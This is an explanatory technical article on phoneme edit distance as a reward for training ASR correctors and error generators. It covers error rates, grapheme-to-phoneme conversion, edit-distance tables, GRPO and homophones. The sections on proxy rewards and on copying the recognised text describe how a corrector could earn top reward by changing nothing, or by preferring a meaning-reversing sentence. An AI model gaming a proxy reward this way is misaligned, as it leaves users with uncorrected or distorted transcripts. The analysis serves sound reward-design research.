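# Phoneme edit distance as a training reward for correcting speech recognition errors

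## Recognition errors, correction models and training rewards

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text. Speech recognisers take dictation, caption videos and pass spoken commands to voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Many of their errors sound much like what the speaker said but mean something else. Researchers train some language models to correct the recognised text and others to produce realistic errors for use as training data. Both kinds of training need a way to score a model's output. One possible score is phoneme edit distance. To calculate it, a program converts two sentences into phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words in a language (such as the first sounds of "pat" and "bat"), and counts how many have to change to turn one sentence into the other.

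### What a recogniser outputs

Older recognisers had separate parts for turning audio into speech sounds, sounds into spellings, and spellings into likely sentences. Current ones do all of this in a single network, but the logic is similar. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) describes the system as working out speech sounds from the audio and then predicting the most probable word sequence that fits them.

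The accuracy of speech recognition depends heavily on the recording. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), reports that the best systems of 2023 and 2024 got roughly 1.4% of words wrong on clean audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5% at dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Even low error rates add up over a conversation. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) reports recognition errors in 4.1% of utterances but 18.2% of dialogues in a sample of Alexa dialogues about cooking and home repairs.

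A speech recogniser compares many possible transcripts and can output the best few as a ranked list, called an N-best list. Alexa's list contains up to five. *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2023) includes an N-best list for a speaker who said that something "blew my mind". The first and second transcripts had "blue my mind", the third had "blew" and the fourth had "blow". "Blue" and "blew" are pronounced the same, so sound alone can't distinguish them.

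In Amazon's example of a recognition error, a customer asked for the American rock band Imagine Dragons by saying "play imagine dragons". The recogniser wrote "play maj and dragons", which has most of the right sounds but not the band's name. When "imagine" is said quickly, its weak first vowel nearly disappears and the rest of the word runs into the "d" of "dragons".

Harrington and colleagues measured how often recognition errors sound like the words actually spoken. They ran five-minute stretches of conversation from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester through CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, and found 1,341 errors, around 10% of the transcripts. About 59% were substitutions, where the recogniser wrote the wrong words, and the researchers graded each of these by hand. In 63.7% of substitutions, the wrong words shared some sounds with the right ones,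 and another 4.8% were exact homophones, such as "breaks" for "brakes". Yet 88.5% of substitutions lost the original meaning, as when "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, became "good monkey". About a quarter (26.5%) sounded right and made sense in context but meant something different, so a human checker will probably miss them.

The study tested one recogniser on one small group of speakers, and Harrington and colleagues call their grading relatively subjective. The category "some phonetic similarity" is also loose enough to include "problem" for "prompt". Most substitutions sounded at least somewhat like the words spoken, but nearly a third (31.5%) did not sound like them at all. This often happened because the recogniser produced a grammatical sentence instead of matching the sounds, as when "I were like" became "I don't like".

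### Counting errors

To put a number on recognised text, researchers compare it with a reference transcript, a human-checked record of what the speaker said. The comparison rests on the Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Counting in words and dividing by the length of the reference gives the word error rate:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

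Harrington and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of word error rate (WER) with the sentence "I was at home". The transcripts "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each differ from this four-word sentence by one word, so they all have a WER of 25%. In a police interview, the added "not" might matter a great deal, while nobody would care about the missing "at".

WER can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words that nobody said. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a WER of 228% for one model on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Insertions accounted for 195 percentage points.

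The character error rate (CER) and phoneme error rate (PER) apply the same formula to letters and to speech sounds, and the results can differ sharply. In another of its errors, CrisperWhisper transcribed "They're Sikh" as "They're seek". One of the two words is wrong, so the WER is 50%. Correcting it takes three character edits, and the sentence has twelve characters, counting the space and the apostrophe, so the CER is 25%. The two sentences sound identical, so the PER is zero. Written text does not come with phonemes, so a program has to predict them from spelling and context, a step known as grapheme-to-phoneme conversion (G2P).

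### Error correction and query rewriting

Error correction means rewriting the recognised text to match what the speaker said. A cautious method only re-ranks the N-best list and picks an entry from it. Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, call this rescoring and keep the word "correction" for methods that generate a new transcript. For one recogniser that Ma and colleagues tested on audiobooks, always choosing the best of the five entries would have cut the WER from 6.90% to 4.59%. Re-ranking cannot help when the right words are not on the list, which gives large language models an advantage. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, notes that these models can correct errors with words that appear in none of the alternatives.

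That freedom can introduce new errors. Ma and colleagues asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT to correct the audiobook transcripts. When it was given five alternatives, the WER fell slightly, to 6.64%. When it was given only the top transcript, the WER rose to 8.25%, because the model made many unnecessary changes to make sentences more "reasonable". Correcting the top transcript alone still helped on two other test sets, where the recogniser had made many more errors. On TED talks, for instance, it cut the WER from 13.53% to 11.95%. Unnecessary changes therefore seem to do the most harm when the original transcript has few errors.

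Overall error rates tend to hide the errors that correction introduces, because repairs offset them. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted repairs and new errors separately. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, transcribe three sets of recordings and then correct its own drafts. Without the audio, it introduced errors into 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of the drafts that had been perfect, compared with 2.6%, 1.0% and 2.3% with the audio. The third set was English medical dictation, where the text-only corrections left the overall WER no worse. In one of those drafts, the model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

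The comparison does not isolate the effect of the audio, because the instructions changed too, though the text-only instructions were stricter and told the model to leave a fragment alone if unsure. The fault is also not universal. Voxtral, a second model in the same study, rarely edited anything, and giving it the audio did not consistently reduce the damage it did.

Peyghan and colleagues warn that correctors working from text alone may substitute words that fit the context but not the pronunciation. Rewarding a corrector for staying close to the sound, as measured by a phoneme score, would discourage those substitutions. It would help less with confusions such as "hair" and "hearing", which share sounds.

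Voice assistants use a related technique called query rewriting. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Amazon built for Alexa, which rewrites requests after speech recognition and before interpretation. For example, it looks up "play maj and dragons" and replaces it with "play imagine dragons". Amazon mined the replacements from three months of customer logs, since people often rephrase a failed request until it works. Annotators judged 93.4% of a sample of 5,679 rewrites accurate, and in a live test the system cut failed requests by more than 30%.

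Unlike error correction, query rewriting aims to produce a request that the assistant can act on and that carries the customer's intention, whether or not the customer said those words. Some of Amazon's good rewrites therefore have nothing to do with sound. For example, "turn the volume to half" becomes "volume five", and "don't ever play that song again" becomes "thumbs down this song". A bad rewrite turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne", which is a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request had often failed for a while, so customers gave up and asked for something similar, and the system treated the second request as a correction of the first.

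### Learning from examples and learning from a reward

Correctors are usually trained on pairs of recognised text and reference transcripts. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the reference, given the correct words before it. Such pairs are costly to collect, and a model trained on one recogniser's errors may do poorly on another's, so some researchers generate pairs artificially. In *Pattern-aware Data Augmentation for Query Rewriting in Voice Assistant Systems*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020) used a reward computed from phonemes to train a model at Amazon to corrupt good requests, such as turning "play love by wale" into "play law by wale".

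*Self-critical Sequence Training for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes two further drawbacks of learning from pairs, in the context of recognisers. Training maximises the probability of the reference text, but people judge the system by WER. The model also always continues from correct words in training, so it never practises continuing after its own mistakes.

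Training on a reward addresses both. The model writes a complete sentence, and a program scores it. Edit distance changes in whole steps, so the usual training methods have no useful gradient. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by sampling several outputs from the model and making each one more likely in proportion to its reward. In practice, they first subtract a baseline from each reward, roughly the expected reward for that input, so that outputs scoring below it become less likely.

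Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has a cheap way of getting the baseline. Earlier methods trained a second model, a "critic", to estimate it. GRPO takes a group of outputs for the same input and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

As *OR Else* (2026) explains, an output's advantage is positive if it scored above the group mean and negative if it scored below. Suppose a corrector receives "play maj and dragons" and produces the four outputs below. The reward is minus the WER, one of the rewards that Shivakumar and colleagues used, measured against the three-word reference "play imagine dragons". The group mean is −0.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.24.

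| Output | Word errors | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| play imagine dragons | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| play magic dragons | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| play my dragons | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| play maj and dragons | 2 | −0.67 | −1.41 |

Training makes the first output more likely and the last less likely, but neither favors nor penalizes the middle two. Unlike WER, a reward for closeness in phonemes gives partial credit to a wrong word that sounds like the right one. It would therefore score "magic" above "my", since "magic" shares most of its sounds with "imagine" and "my" shares very few.

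The method compares each output's reward only with the rewards of the other outputs for the same sentence. If all four outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that sentence. If all four are bad but their rewards differ, the one with the highest reward still gets a positive advantage. GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, a term in training that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of its starting version. This limits how far repeated updates of this kind can change the model. Shivakumar and colleagues saw no significant divergence in WER when they removed the penalty, but their reward in that test was WER itself, so they measured the same quantity the model was trained to improve.

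### Sound as a stand-in for meaning

A proxy reward is a measurable score used in training in place of a goal that is hard to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that proxies are used because what people want is expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. They consider a proxy misspecified whenever it ranks outputs in a different order than the true goal would.

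Error correction and query rewriting aim to recover what the speaker meant. Checking this would take a person who understands the request, for every one of the many outputs a model produces in training. A program can compare phonemes with very little computation, and the comparison is informative because recognition errors so often sound like the correct words, though it only measures similarity in sound.

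A case that fails the test is easy to find. One speaker in the study of Bradford and Leicester English said "I did look at that", and CrisperWhisper wrote "I didn't look at that". A corrector might output both this sentence and "I looked at that". The exact words would score higher than either if the model produced them. Of these two, a listener would choose "I looked at that", because it nearly preserves the meaning while the other reverses it. But in standard dictionary pronunciations, "I looked at that" is four phoneme edits away from what the speaker said, and "I didn't look at that" is three. If the group contains just these two outputs and the reward is for closeness in phonemes, GRPO gives "I didn't look at that" an advantage of +1 and "I looked at that" an advantage of −1.

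## How two sentences become a phonetic reward

A phonetic reward is the phoneme edit distance between two sentences, divided by a length. To reward closeness, the program subtracts the result from one. A reward for a corrector would naturally compare the model's output with the reference transcript. Chen and colleagues at Amazon trained a model to corrupt good requests, and they compared each corrupted request with the original. Their example of "play love by wale" and "play law by wale" (Wale is an American rapper) is short enough to work through by hand.

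### From spelling to phonemes

English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation, so G2P tools for English rely heavily on a dictionary. Chen and colleagues used Park and Kim's *g2p_en* (2018), a free Python package that researchers still use. In *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition*, Poncelet and Van hamme (2026) trained a recogniser to write out phonemes before words, then ran *g2p_en* on its transcripts and the reference transcripts to get a PER from text alone. On one set of clean audiobook recordings, this training cut the WER by 29% and the PER by almost 50%, which suggests that the remaining errors sounded closer to the right words.

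The package first writes out numbers and some symbols and abbreviations as words, so "$250" becomes "two hundred fifty dollars" and "e.g." becomes "for example". This removes many differences that are only in notation, but not all of them. If the reference transcript has "two hundred and fifty dollars" and the recogniser wrote "$250", the missing "and" adds three phonemes to the distance, even though the amount is right.

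The package next handles homographs, words with one spelling and several pronunciations, by labeling each word's part of speech and using the label to choose a pronunciation. In the demonstration sentence "I refuse to collect the refuse around here", it gives the verb as R IH F Y UW Z and the noun as R EH F Y UW Z. The first vowel correctly changes, but the printed output ends both words in Z, even though Park and Kim themselves give the noun a final "s" sound. Part of speech doesn't help with "bass", which is a noun whether it means the fish or the guitar.

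The package looks up other words in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMUdict*, a free dictionary of North American pronunciations. The dictionary represents each phoneme with one or two capital letters. For example, AH is the vowel of "hut", AO the vowel of "ought" and EY the vowel of "ate". The package gets its copy from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit, which lists 39 phonemes and 127,069 entries. Of those words, 7,669 have two or more pronunciations, many of them variants from fast speech, and a program has to choose one. The university does not guarantee the dictionary's accuracy and tells users to expect "errors, omissions and inconsistencies".

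For words missing from the dictionary, a small neural network predicts phonemes from the spelling. It does well on "activationist", a rare word made of familiar parts, but names are harder. Even a name that is also a dictionary word can get the wrong pronunciation. The rapper's name has two syllables, "WAH-lay", while the English noun "wale" sounds like "whale". With the noun's pronunciation, the two requests come out as follows.

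| Request | Phonemes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| play love by wale | P L EY · L AH V · B AY · W EY L | 11 |
| play law by wale | P L EY · L AO · B AY · W EY L | 10 |

The rapper's own pronunciation would add one phoneme to both rows and leave the distance between them unchanged.

### Counting the edits

A person can see that changing AH to AO and deleting V is enough here, but a program needs a procedure that finds the fewest edits for any pair of sequences. The standard procedure, which Wagner and Fischer published in 1974, fills in a table of distances between longer and longer beginnings of the two sequences.

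Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i phonemes of one sequence and the first j phonemes of the other. Turning i phonemes into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i. Building j phonemes from nothing takes j insertions, so D(0, j) = j. Every other cell depends on three of its neighbors:

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

The three options are to delete a phoneme, insert one, or pair the two current phonemes. Pairing them adds c to the distance, where c is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ.

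Identical stretches at the start and end of the two sentences never change the distance, so "play" and "wale" can be left out. The table for "love by" (down the side) and "law by" (across the top) is then:

| | start | L | AO | B | AY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **L** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **AH** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **V** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **B** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
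| **AY** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In the cell where AH meets AO, coming from above or from the left gives 1 + 1 = 2. Coming diagonally gives 0 + 1 = 1, because the phonemes differ, and the program keeps this smaller total. One row down, where V meets AO, the program can come from above, which deletes V, or diagonally, which amounts to deleting AH and turning V into AO. Both routes total 2. Matching B with B and AY with AY then adds nothing, so the bottom right corner holds the answer, 2.

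The full table for the two requests has 132 cells, which a computer fills almost instantly.

### Dividing by length

Two wrong phonemes are a bigger failure in a one-word request than in a long one, so the program divides the distance by a length. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a distance of 2/11, about 0.18, and a similarity of 1 − 2/11, about 0.82. With this divisor, both values always stay between 0 and 1. The number of edits can't exceed the length of the longer sequence, because the program can always substitute every phoneme in the shorter sequence and then insert or delete the rest.

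Dividing by the length of the reference transcript gives the PER. This is again 2/11 with "play love by wale" as the reference, but 2/10 with "play law by wale", so the result depends on which sentence is the reference. PER also has no upper limit, for the same reason that WER can exceed 100%. Suppose the reference is "stop" (S T AA P) and the model writes "stop stop stop". Eight insertions divided by four reference phonemes give a distance of 2 and a similarity of −1. Dividing by the longer sequence instead gives a distance of 8/12 and a similarity of 0.33. An empty output has a similarity of 0 under both rules, so repeating the word scores worse than writing nothing under the first rule and better under the second.

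Other measures count matching phonemes. *Retraining-free Customized ASR for Enharmonic Words Based on a Named-Entity-Aware Model* (Sudo, Hata and Nakadai, 2023) defines similarity as twice the number of matching phonemes divided by the sum of the two lengths. The system handles Japanese personal names that sound the same but are written differently, such as the many spellings of "Abe". It compares the phonemes of a spoken name with those of every name on a user's list, and substitutes the best match if the similarity is above a threshold.

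Partial credit for near matches helped. When Sudo and colleagues substituted only on an exact phoneme match, the CER on names in one test was 28.6%. It fell to 19.8% with a threshold of 0.5, but rose to 27.6% with no threshold, partly because the system replaced words that were not names. However, they used the score to choose from a fixed list, which is much safer than using it to reward a model that can write anything.

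The four calculations below give quite different numbers for the same pair of sentences. The second sentence in each pair is the reference.

| Similarity | "law" request against "love" request | "stop stop stop" against "stop" | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − distance / longer length | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 − distance / reference length | 0.82 | −1.00 | No limit |
| 1 − distance / sum of lengths | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0, if one text is empty |
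| 2 × matches / sum of lengths | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0 |

A phonetic similarity of 0.9 is hard to interpret without the formula used to calculate it. Chen and colleagues state that all their rewards lie between 0 and 1, but they don't state what they divided the edit distance by. Dividing by the reference's length can give values above 1, so they must have either used a different divisor or capped those values.

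The same error also lowers the similarity less in a longer sentence. When the divisor is the longer length, "love" and "law" have a similarity of only 0.33 on their own, compared with 0.82 inside the four-word request. How much this matters depends on the training method. Under GRPO, dividing every distance in the group by the same reference length gives exactly the same advantages as the raw edit counts, because the group's standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Dividing by the longer sequence does change the advantages, because a long output gets a larger divisor than a short one. If the program adds the phonetic reward to another reward, both divisors matter because they affect how much weight the phonetic reward carries.

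### Stress marks, spaces and full stops

The phoneme lists so far leave out some of what *g2p_en* returns. Each vowel in its output carries a stress digit (1 for main, 2 for secondary, 0 for none), and the list also contains the spaces between words and some of the punctuation. Whoever writes the reward has to decide whether to keep these extra symbols.

Stress digits make no difference to the "love" and "law" requests, since AH1 to AO1 is one substitution, just like AH to AO, but they do affect "permit". *Pronouncing API Reference*, the documentation of another tool built on the same dictionary, lists the pronunciations P ER0 M IH1 T and P ER1 M IH2 T. With the digits, two of the five symbols differ and the similarity is 0.6. Without them, the pronunciations are identical. Keeping the digits penalises a shift of stress as much as a completely different vowel, which seems too much for a score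 that is supposed to track what a recogniser might mishear.

Counting spaces as symbols can raise or lower the score. It lengthens the two requests to 14 and 13 symbols but leaves the distance at 2, so the similarity rises from 0.82 to 0.86 just because three spaces match. "Ice cream" and "I scream" have the same phonemes, with the space in a different place. Their similarity is 1 without spaces but 0.71 with them, because moving the space takes two edits in seven symbols. Recognisers often put word boundaries in the wrong place, as in "maj and dragons", so a score for sound alone should probably ignore spaces.

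Counting punctuation is the hardest choice to justify. When a sentence ends in a full stop, *g2p_en* adds a space and the full stop to its list. If a program compares the raw lists, "play love by wale" with a full stop is two edits away from the same request without one, the same distance as between "love" and "law". Poncelet and Van hamme removed punctuation before computing their error rates.

Another mistake is to join the phoneme codes into one string and pass it to an ordinary text-comparison function, which compares characters instead of phonemes. The "love" request becomes a string of 19 characters, including stress digits, and the similarity rises to 0.89. Worse, changing AH to AO now counts as one edit while changing AH to IY counts as two, only because of how the codes are spelled.

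### Making similar sounds cheaper to swap

Levenshtein distance weights every substitution equally. The V at the end of "love" differs from F only in that the vocal cords vibrate, yet replacing V with F counts as much as replacing it with SH. So "play laugh by wale" (L AE F) and "play lash by wale" (L AE SH) are both two edits from the original, as is "play law by wale".

A weighted edit distance gives each pair of phonemes its own cost. These costs replace the ones used earlier in the recurrence, and the table otherwise works as before. O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*, used this method to align sentences read aloud by non-native English speakers with a recogniser's transcripts. One Mandarin speaker read a sentence ending in "his" (HH IH Z), and the recogniser wrote "ease" (IY Z). Plain Levenshtein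 distance gives the same total cost whether HH became IY and IH was dropped, or HH was dropped and IH became IY. The second explanation is much more likely, because people often drop an "h" and the two vowels sound similar.

O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen took their edit weights from a matrix of phoneme similarity, which reflects how the phonemes sound, where they tend to occur, and how readily speakers add or drop them. The matrix includes an empty symbol for "no phoneme", so an insertion or deletion is a substitution with that symbol. With these weights, deleting HH adds less to the distance than deleting IH, which breaks the tie.

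The same thing happens with "love" and "law". Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that changing AH to AO counts as 0.4, deleting V counts as 0.8, and turning V into a vowel counts as 1. The program then changes AH to AO and deletes V, for a total of 1.2 instead of 2. Dividing by 11 gives a distance of 0.11 and a similarity of 0.89. Dividing by the longer length still keeps the score between 0 and 1, as long as no single edit counts for more than 1.

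Choosing a source for the costs is difficult because people and recognisers confuse sounds differently. For the Hindi speakers in the same study, the recogniser replaced OY (as in "toy") with AY (as in "hide") in 25.0% of cases, while human annotators heard that substitution in 5.0%. The most common substitute was usually the same for both, but its frequency often differed. Costs based on the recogniser's own confusions would seem the better choice for a model meant to produce realistic recognition errors.

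Weighting lowers the penalty for near misses, so it also lowers the reward for fixing them. This is a drawback when training a corrector, because near misses are most of what it is meant to fix. With the invented costs above, correcting "law" to "love" raises the similarity by 0.11, compared with 0.18 under the plain count.

### Rewarding closeness or distance

The same calculation can reward a model's output for sounding like the other sentence or for sounding different from it. Suppose a model receives "play love by wale", the program scores its outputs against that request, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages. The output "play jazz by wale" is three edits away from the request because "jazz" (JH AE Z) shares no phonemes with "love" (L AH V).

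| Output | Normalised distance | Advantage, closeness rewarded | Advantage, distance rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| play love by wale | 0 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| play law by wale | 2/11 | −0.27 | +0.27 |
| play jazz by wale | 3/11 | −1.07 | +1.07 |

Changing the sign of the distance reverses the direction of every training update. Subtracting the distance from one has the same effect as changing its sign. Rewards of 9/11 and −2/11 lead to the same advantages, because adding 1 to every score also adds 1 to the mean.

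A corrector scored against the reference transcript should clearly be rewarded for closeness. The choice is harder for a model that generates errors. If the reward is for closeness to the input, an exact copy scores highest, but it contains no error. If the reward is for distance, replacing "love" with "jazz" scores higher than replacing it with "law", although a recogniser is far more likely to write "law". A useful training example lies between the two extremes, and neither reward is highest there. Chen and colleagues describe recognition errors as similar in sound, but the formula they print measures distance.

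### Training on a score that has no gradient

Neural networks usually learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would change the score. This doesn't work with edit distance because a tiny change in the parameters does not alter the phonemes of a sentence the model has already written, and so does not change the distance.

The change does alter how likely the model is to write each sentence. Suppose a corrector writes "play love by wale" with probability 0.6 and "play law by wale" with probability 0.4, and the first is correct. With a reward for closeness, the two outputs score 1 and 0.82. The average reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.82, or about 0.93. If the probabilities move to 0.7 and 0.3, the average rises to about 0.95. The scores are fixed, but their average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a gradient.

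In general the average runs over every sentence y that the model could write, with probability P(y) and reward R(y):

average reward = Σ P(y) × R(y)

Nobody can add up all possible sentences. But the gradient of P(y) equals P(y) times the gradient of log P(y), which makes the gradient of the whole sum an average as well:

gradient of average reward = average of [ R(y) × gradient of log P(y) ]

Policy-gradient methods work because a program can estimate an average from a few sampled sentences. They use the reward only as a number, so the dictionary lookup, the table of edits and the division can all be ordinary code.

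With few samples, the estimate is noisy. In the example above, a sample containing only "law" would make "law" more likely, because 0.82 is positive. Subtracting a baseline from each reward fixes this. Chen and colleagues use the reward of the sentence the current model would produce in actual use. If that sentence is correct, "law" scores 0.82 − 1 = −0.18 and becomes less likely. Subtracting the same number from every score does not bias the gradient, because probabilities add up to one and so the terms this adds to the gradient cancel out on average.

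This approach predates the current generation of language models. Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura (2017), in *Sequence-to-Sequence ASR Optimization via Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a recogniser that produced transcripts letter by letter. The reward was the negative Levenshtein distance between characters. They first trained the recogniser on reference transcripts until it stopped improving, then added the reward, sampling up to 15 transcripts for each recording. On the smaller of their two training sets, the character error rate fell from 17.68% to 15.46% when each transcript got a single score. They also write that single scores were ineffective and made training diverge, which seems inconsistent with that result.

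Scoring each character separately worked better and lowered the CER to 13.90%. Each character's reward is how much it reduces the distance between the transcript so far and the reference. If we apply this to phonemes with "love" as the reference, the distance starts at 3. Adding L reduces it to 2, for a reward of 1, and adding AO leaves it at 2, for a reward of 0. The rewards add up to 1, which is the length of the reference minus the final distance. The best setting also gave each character credit for later improvements, with less credit the later they came.

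A phonetic reward is harder to divide up in this way, because the model writes text and the phonemes depend on context. If a request begins with "refuse", a G2P tool may need the following words to determine whether it is a verb or a noun. Chen and colleagues compute their reward only once the model has finished the sentence, and they give every word in it the same score. If "play law by wale" scores below the baseline, training makes "play", "by" and "wale" less likely along with "law". Training singles out "law" as the wrong word only over many samples, in which the other three words also appear in better sentences.

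## What the score counts as close and what it misses

What a model can learn from a phonetic reward depends on which sentences the formula scores as similar. The similarities below use the longer sentence's length as the divisor and ignore stress marks and spaces. Pronunciations come from a standard dictionary, with plausible guesses for words not in it.

### Fluent text that nobody said

The score is most useful when a model writes a fluent sentence that sounds nothing like the recording. In one audiobook test, the speaker said "rhein and moselle eighteen ninety three", naming two rivers. The standard recogniser that Poncelet and Van hamme trained wrote "romeo and juliet eighteen ninety three". The version that wrote out phonemes first produced "ryan and mozel eighteen ninety three". Each transcript gets two of the six words wrong, so both have a WER of 33%, but their phonetic similarities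 to the reference are about 0.65 and 0.92 respectively. A reader might work out which rivers the speaker meant from "ryan and mozel", but not from "romeo and juliet".

In a sentence about wine from the same tests, the standard recogniser replaced "bouquet" with "beaujolais", while the phoneme-first version wrote "bockay". Beaujolais is a wine, so a score based on meaning might well rate it above a misspelling. But "bockay" is one phoneme edit from "bouquet", while "beaujolais" is four. Language models are good at finding words that suit the topic, so a corrector built on one needs a check that compares sounds.

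### Copying the recognised text

Without a reference transcript, a program can compare the corrector's output with the recognised text instead. An exact copy of that text then always scores 1, so the corrector can get the highest possible reward by correcting nothing.

The table shows this for "play maj and dragons", assuming that "maj" rhymes with "badge". The request in the last row is Ponnusamy and colleagues' example of a customer giving up and asking for something else.

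| Output | Similarity to recognised text | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|
| play maj and dragons | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| play imagine dragons | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| play magic dragons | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| play pop music | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The unrelated request scores far below the others in both columns. But if a GRPO group contains only the first two outputs, scoring them against the recognised text gives the uncorrected sentence an advantage of +1 and the right answer an advantage of −1.

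The penalty for a correct repair also grows with the number of phonemes the recogniser got wrong. *Phonetically-Augmented Discriminative Rescoring for Voice Search Error Correction* (2025) gives an example in which "Sherlock Holmes" was recognised as "Sherhams", with three phonemes missing and others changed. The correct repair has a similarity of only about 0.5 to the recognised text. If the program adds a second reward with equal weight, that reward has to be at least half a point higher for "Sherlock Holmes" than for "Sherhams" to offset the lower similarity. For "imagine dragons", the second reward only has to be an eighth of a point higher for the correct repair.

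Closeness to the recognised text is still a useful limit on what a corrector may change, since many drafts have no errors and should be left as they are. *Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR* (2026) restricts replacements to words that could plausibly have been misheard, then uses the rest of the sentence to choose among them. It also warns that edit-distance rules alone may leave serious errors uncorrected.

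When the reward is based on a reference transcript, copying the speech recognizer's output is no longer the best answer, but it often scores well. For example, "Play maj and dragons" scores 0.88 even though Alexa can't act on it.

### Homophones

The score can't distinguish homophones, even with a reference transcript. "Blew my mind" and "blue my mind" have the same phonemes, so they always get the same score. If every output in a GRPO group sounds like the reference, the score doesn't train the model to prefer the right spelling. Harrington and colleagues found few homophone errors in English.

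Homophones are also a problem when a larger phoneme distance earns a higher reward, as it might for a model that generates errors. Changing "blew" to "blue" then earns zero, the same as leaving the sentence unchanged, although recognisers do make this mistake.

A phoneme-based reward does not penalise a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. This matters for a speech recogniser, which has to get the character right. *SwanVoice* (2026) uses a phoneme-based reward for a system that generates speech from text, because the aim there is correct pronunciation and the exact written character is unimportant.

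Mandarin has far more homophones than English. Each character stands for one syllable, and many characters share a syllable. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) divide the syllable into an opening consonant, the rest of the sounds, and a tone. The words for "cake" (gāo) and "tell" (gào) differ only in tone. A program that compares them in pinyin, the standard romanisation, without tone marks will treat them as identical.

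The model then has to choose the character from context, which may be difficult. Yue and colleagues respelled well-known four-character idioms with characters that sound the same and asked people and language models to recover the originals. People were almost always right, and the models did much worse. In a second test, the models found the punning word in a sentence more than 90% of the time but recovered the word it stood for far less often. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) still describes homophones as difficult for current Mandarin recognisers.

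In *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition*, Magoshi, Sakai and Kawahara (2026) measured how homophone errors change when a recogniser gets better at matching sounds. Their recogniser passes the output of an audio network to a language model, Qwen3.5-2B. For the baseline, they first trained only the audio network on phonemes. For the new version, they also trained the language model to turn phonemes into text, using two million Chinese or one million Japanese sentences. They then trained both versions on recorded speech.

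The researchers compared the character error rate (CER) and the homophone share, the percentage of substitution errors where the wrong text has the same reading as the right text. Each cell gives the baseline first and the new version second.

| Training speech | CER | Homophone share |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, 10 hours | 39.1% → 11.1% | 13.2% → 37.8% |
| Mandarin, 50 hours | 11.2% → 5.7% | 37.4% → 50.1% |
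| Mandarin, full set | 6.5% → 4.1% | 49.7% → 54.1% |
| Japanese, 10 hours | 20.8% → 11.7% | 5.3% → 9.4% |
| Japanese, 36 hours | 13.5% → 9.8% | 7.4% → 10.2% |

The homophone share rose mainly because other errors disappeared. If almost all the errors in the first row were substitutions, homophone errors fell from about 5 to about 4 per hundred characters, while all other errors fell from about 34 to about 7. In one Japanese example, the baseline wrote "ninshiki" (recognition) where the speaker said "kinji" (approximation). In another, the new version wrote "kaiki" meaning recovery from an illness where the speaker meant "kaiki" as in a return.

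More recorded speech had a similar effect. With the full Mandarin set, even the baseline's homophone share was almost 50%. The share did not rise in Urdu or Tatar, where spelling follows pronunciation more closely.

The Mandarin figures include pairs that differ in tone, so the share of exact homophones is lower. Magoshi and colleagues did not test whether extra training on ordinary text would have produced some of the same improvement. They also did not use a phonetic reward, so the study does not show what training on one would do. But a phonetic reward based on pinyin without tones would give no penalty for over half of the substitutions that remain in the best Mandarin system, so it could do little more for that system.

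### Small changes of sound, large changes of meaning

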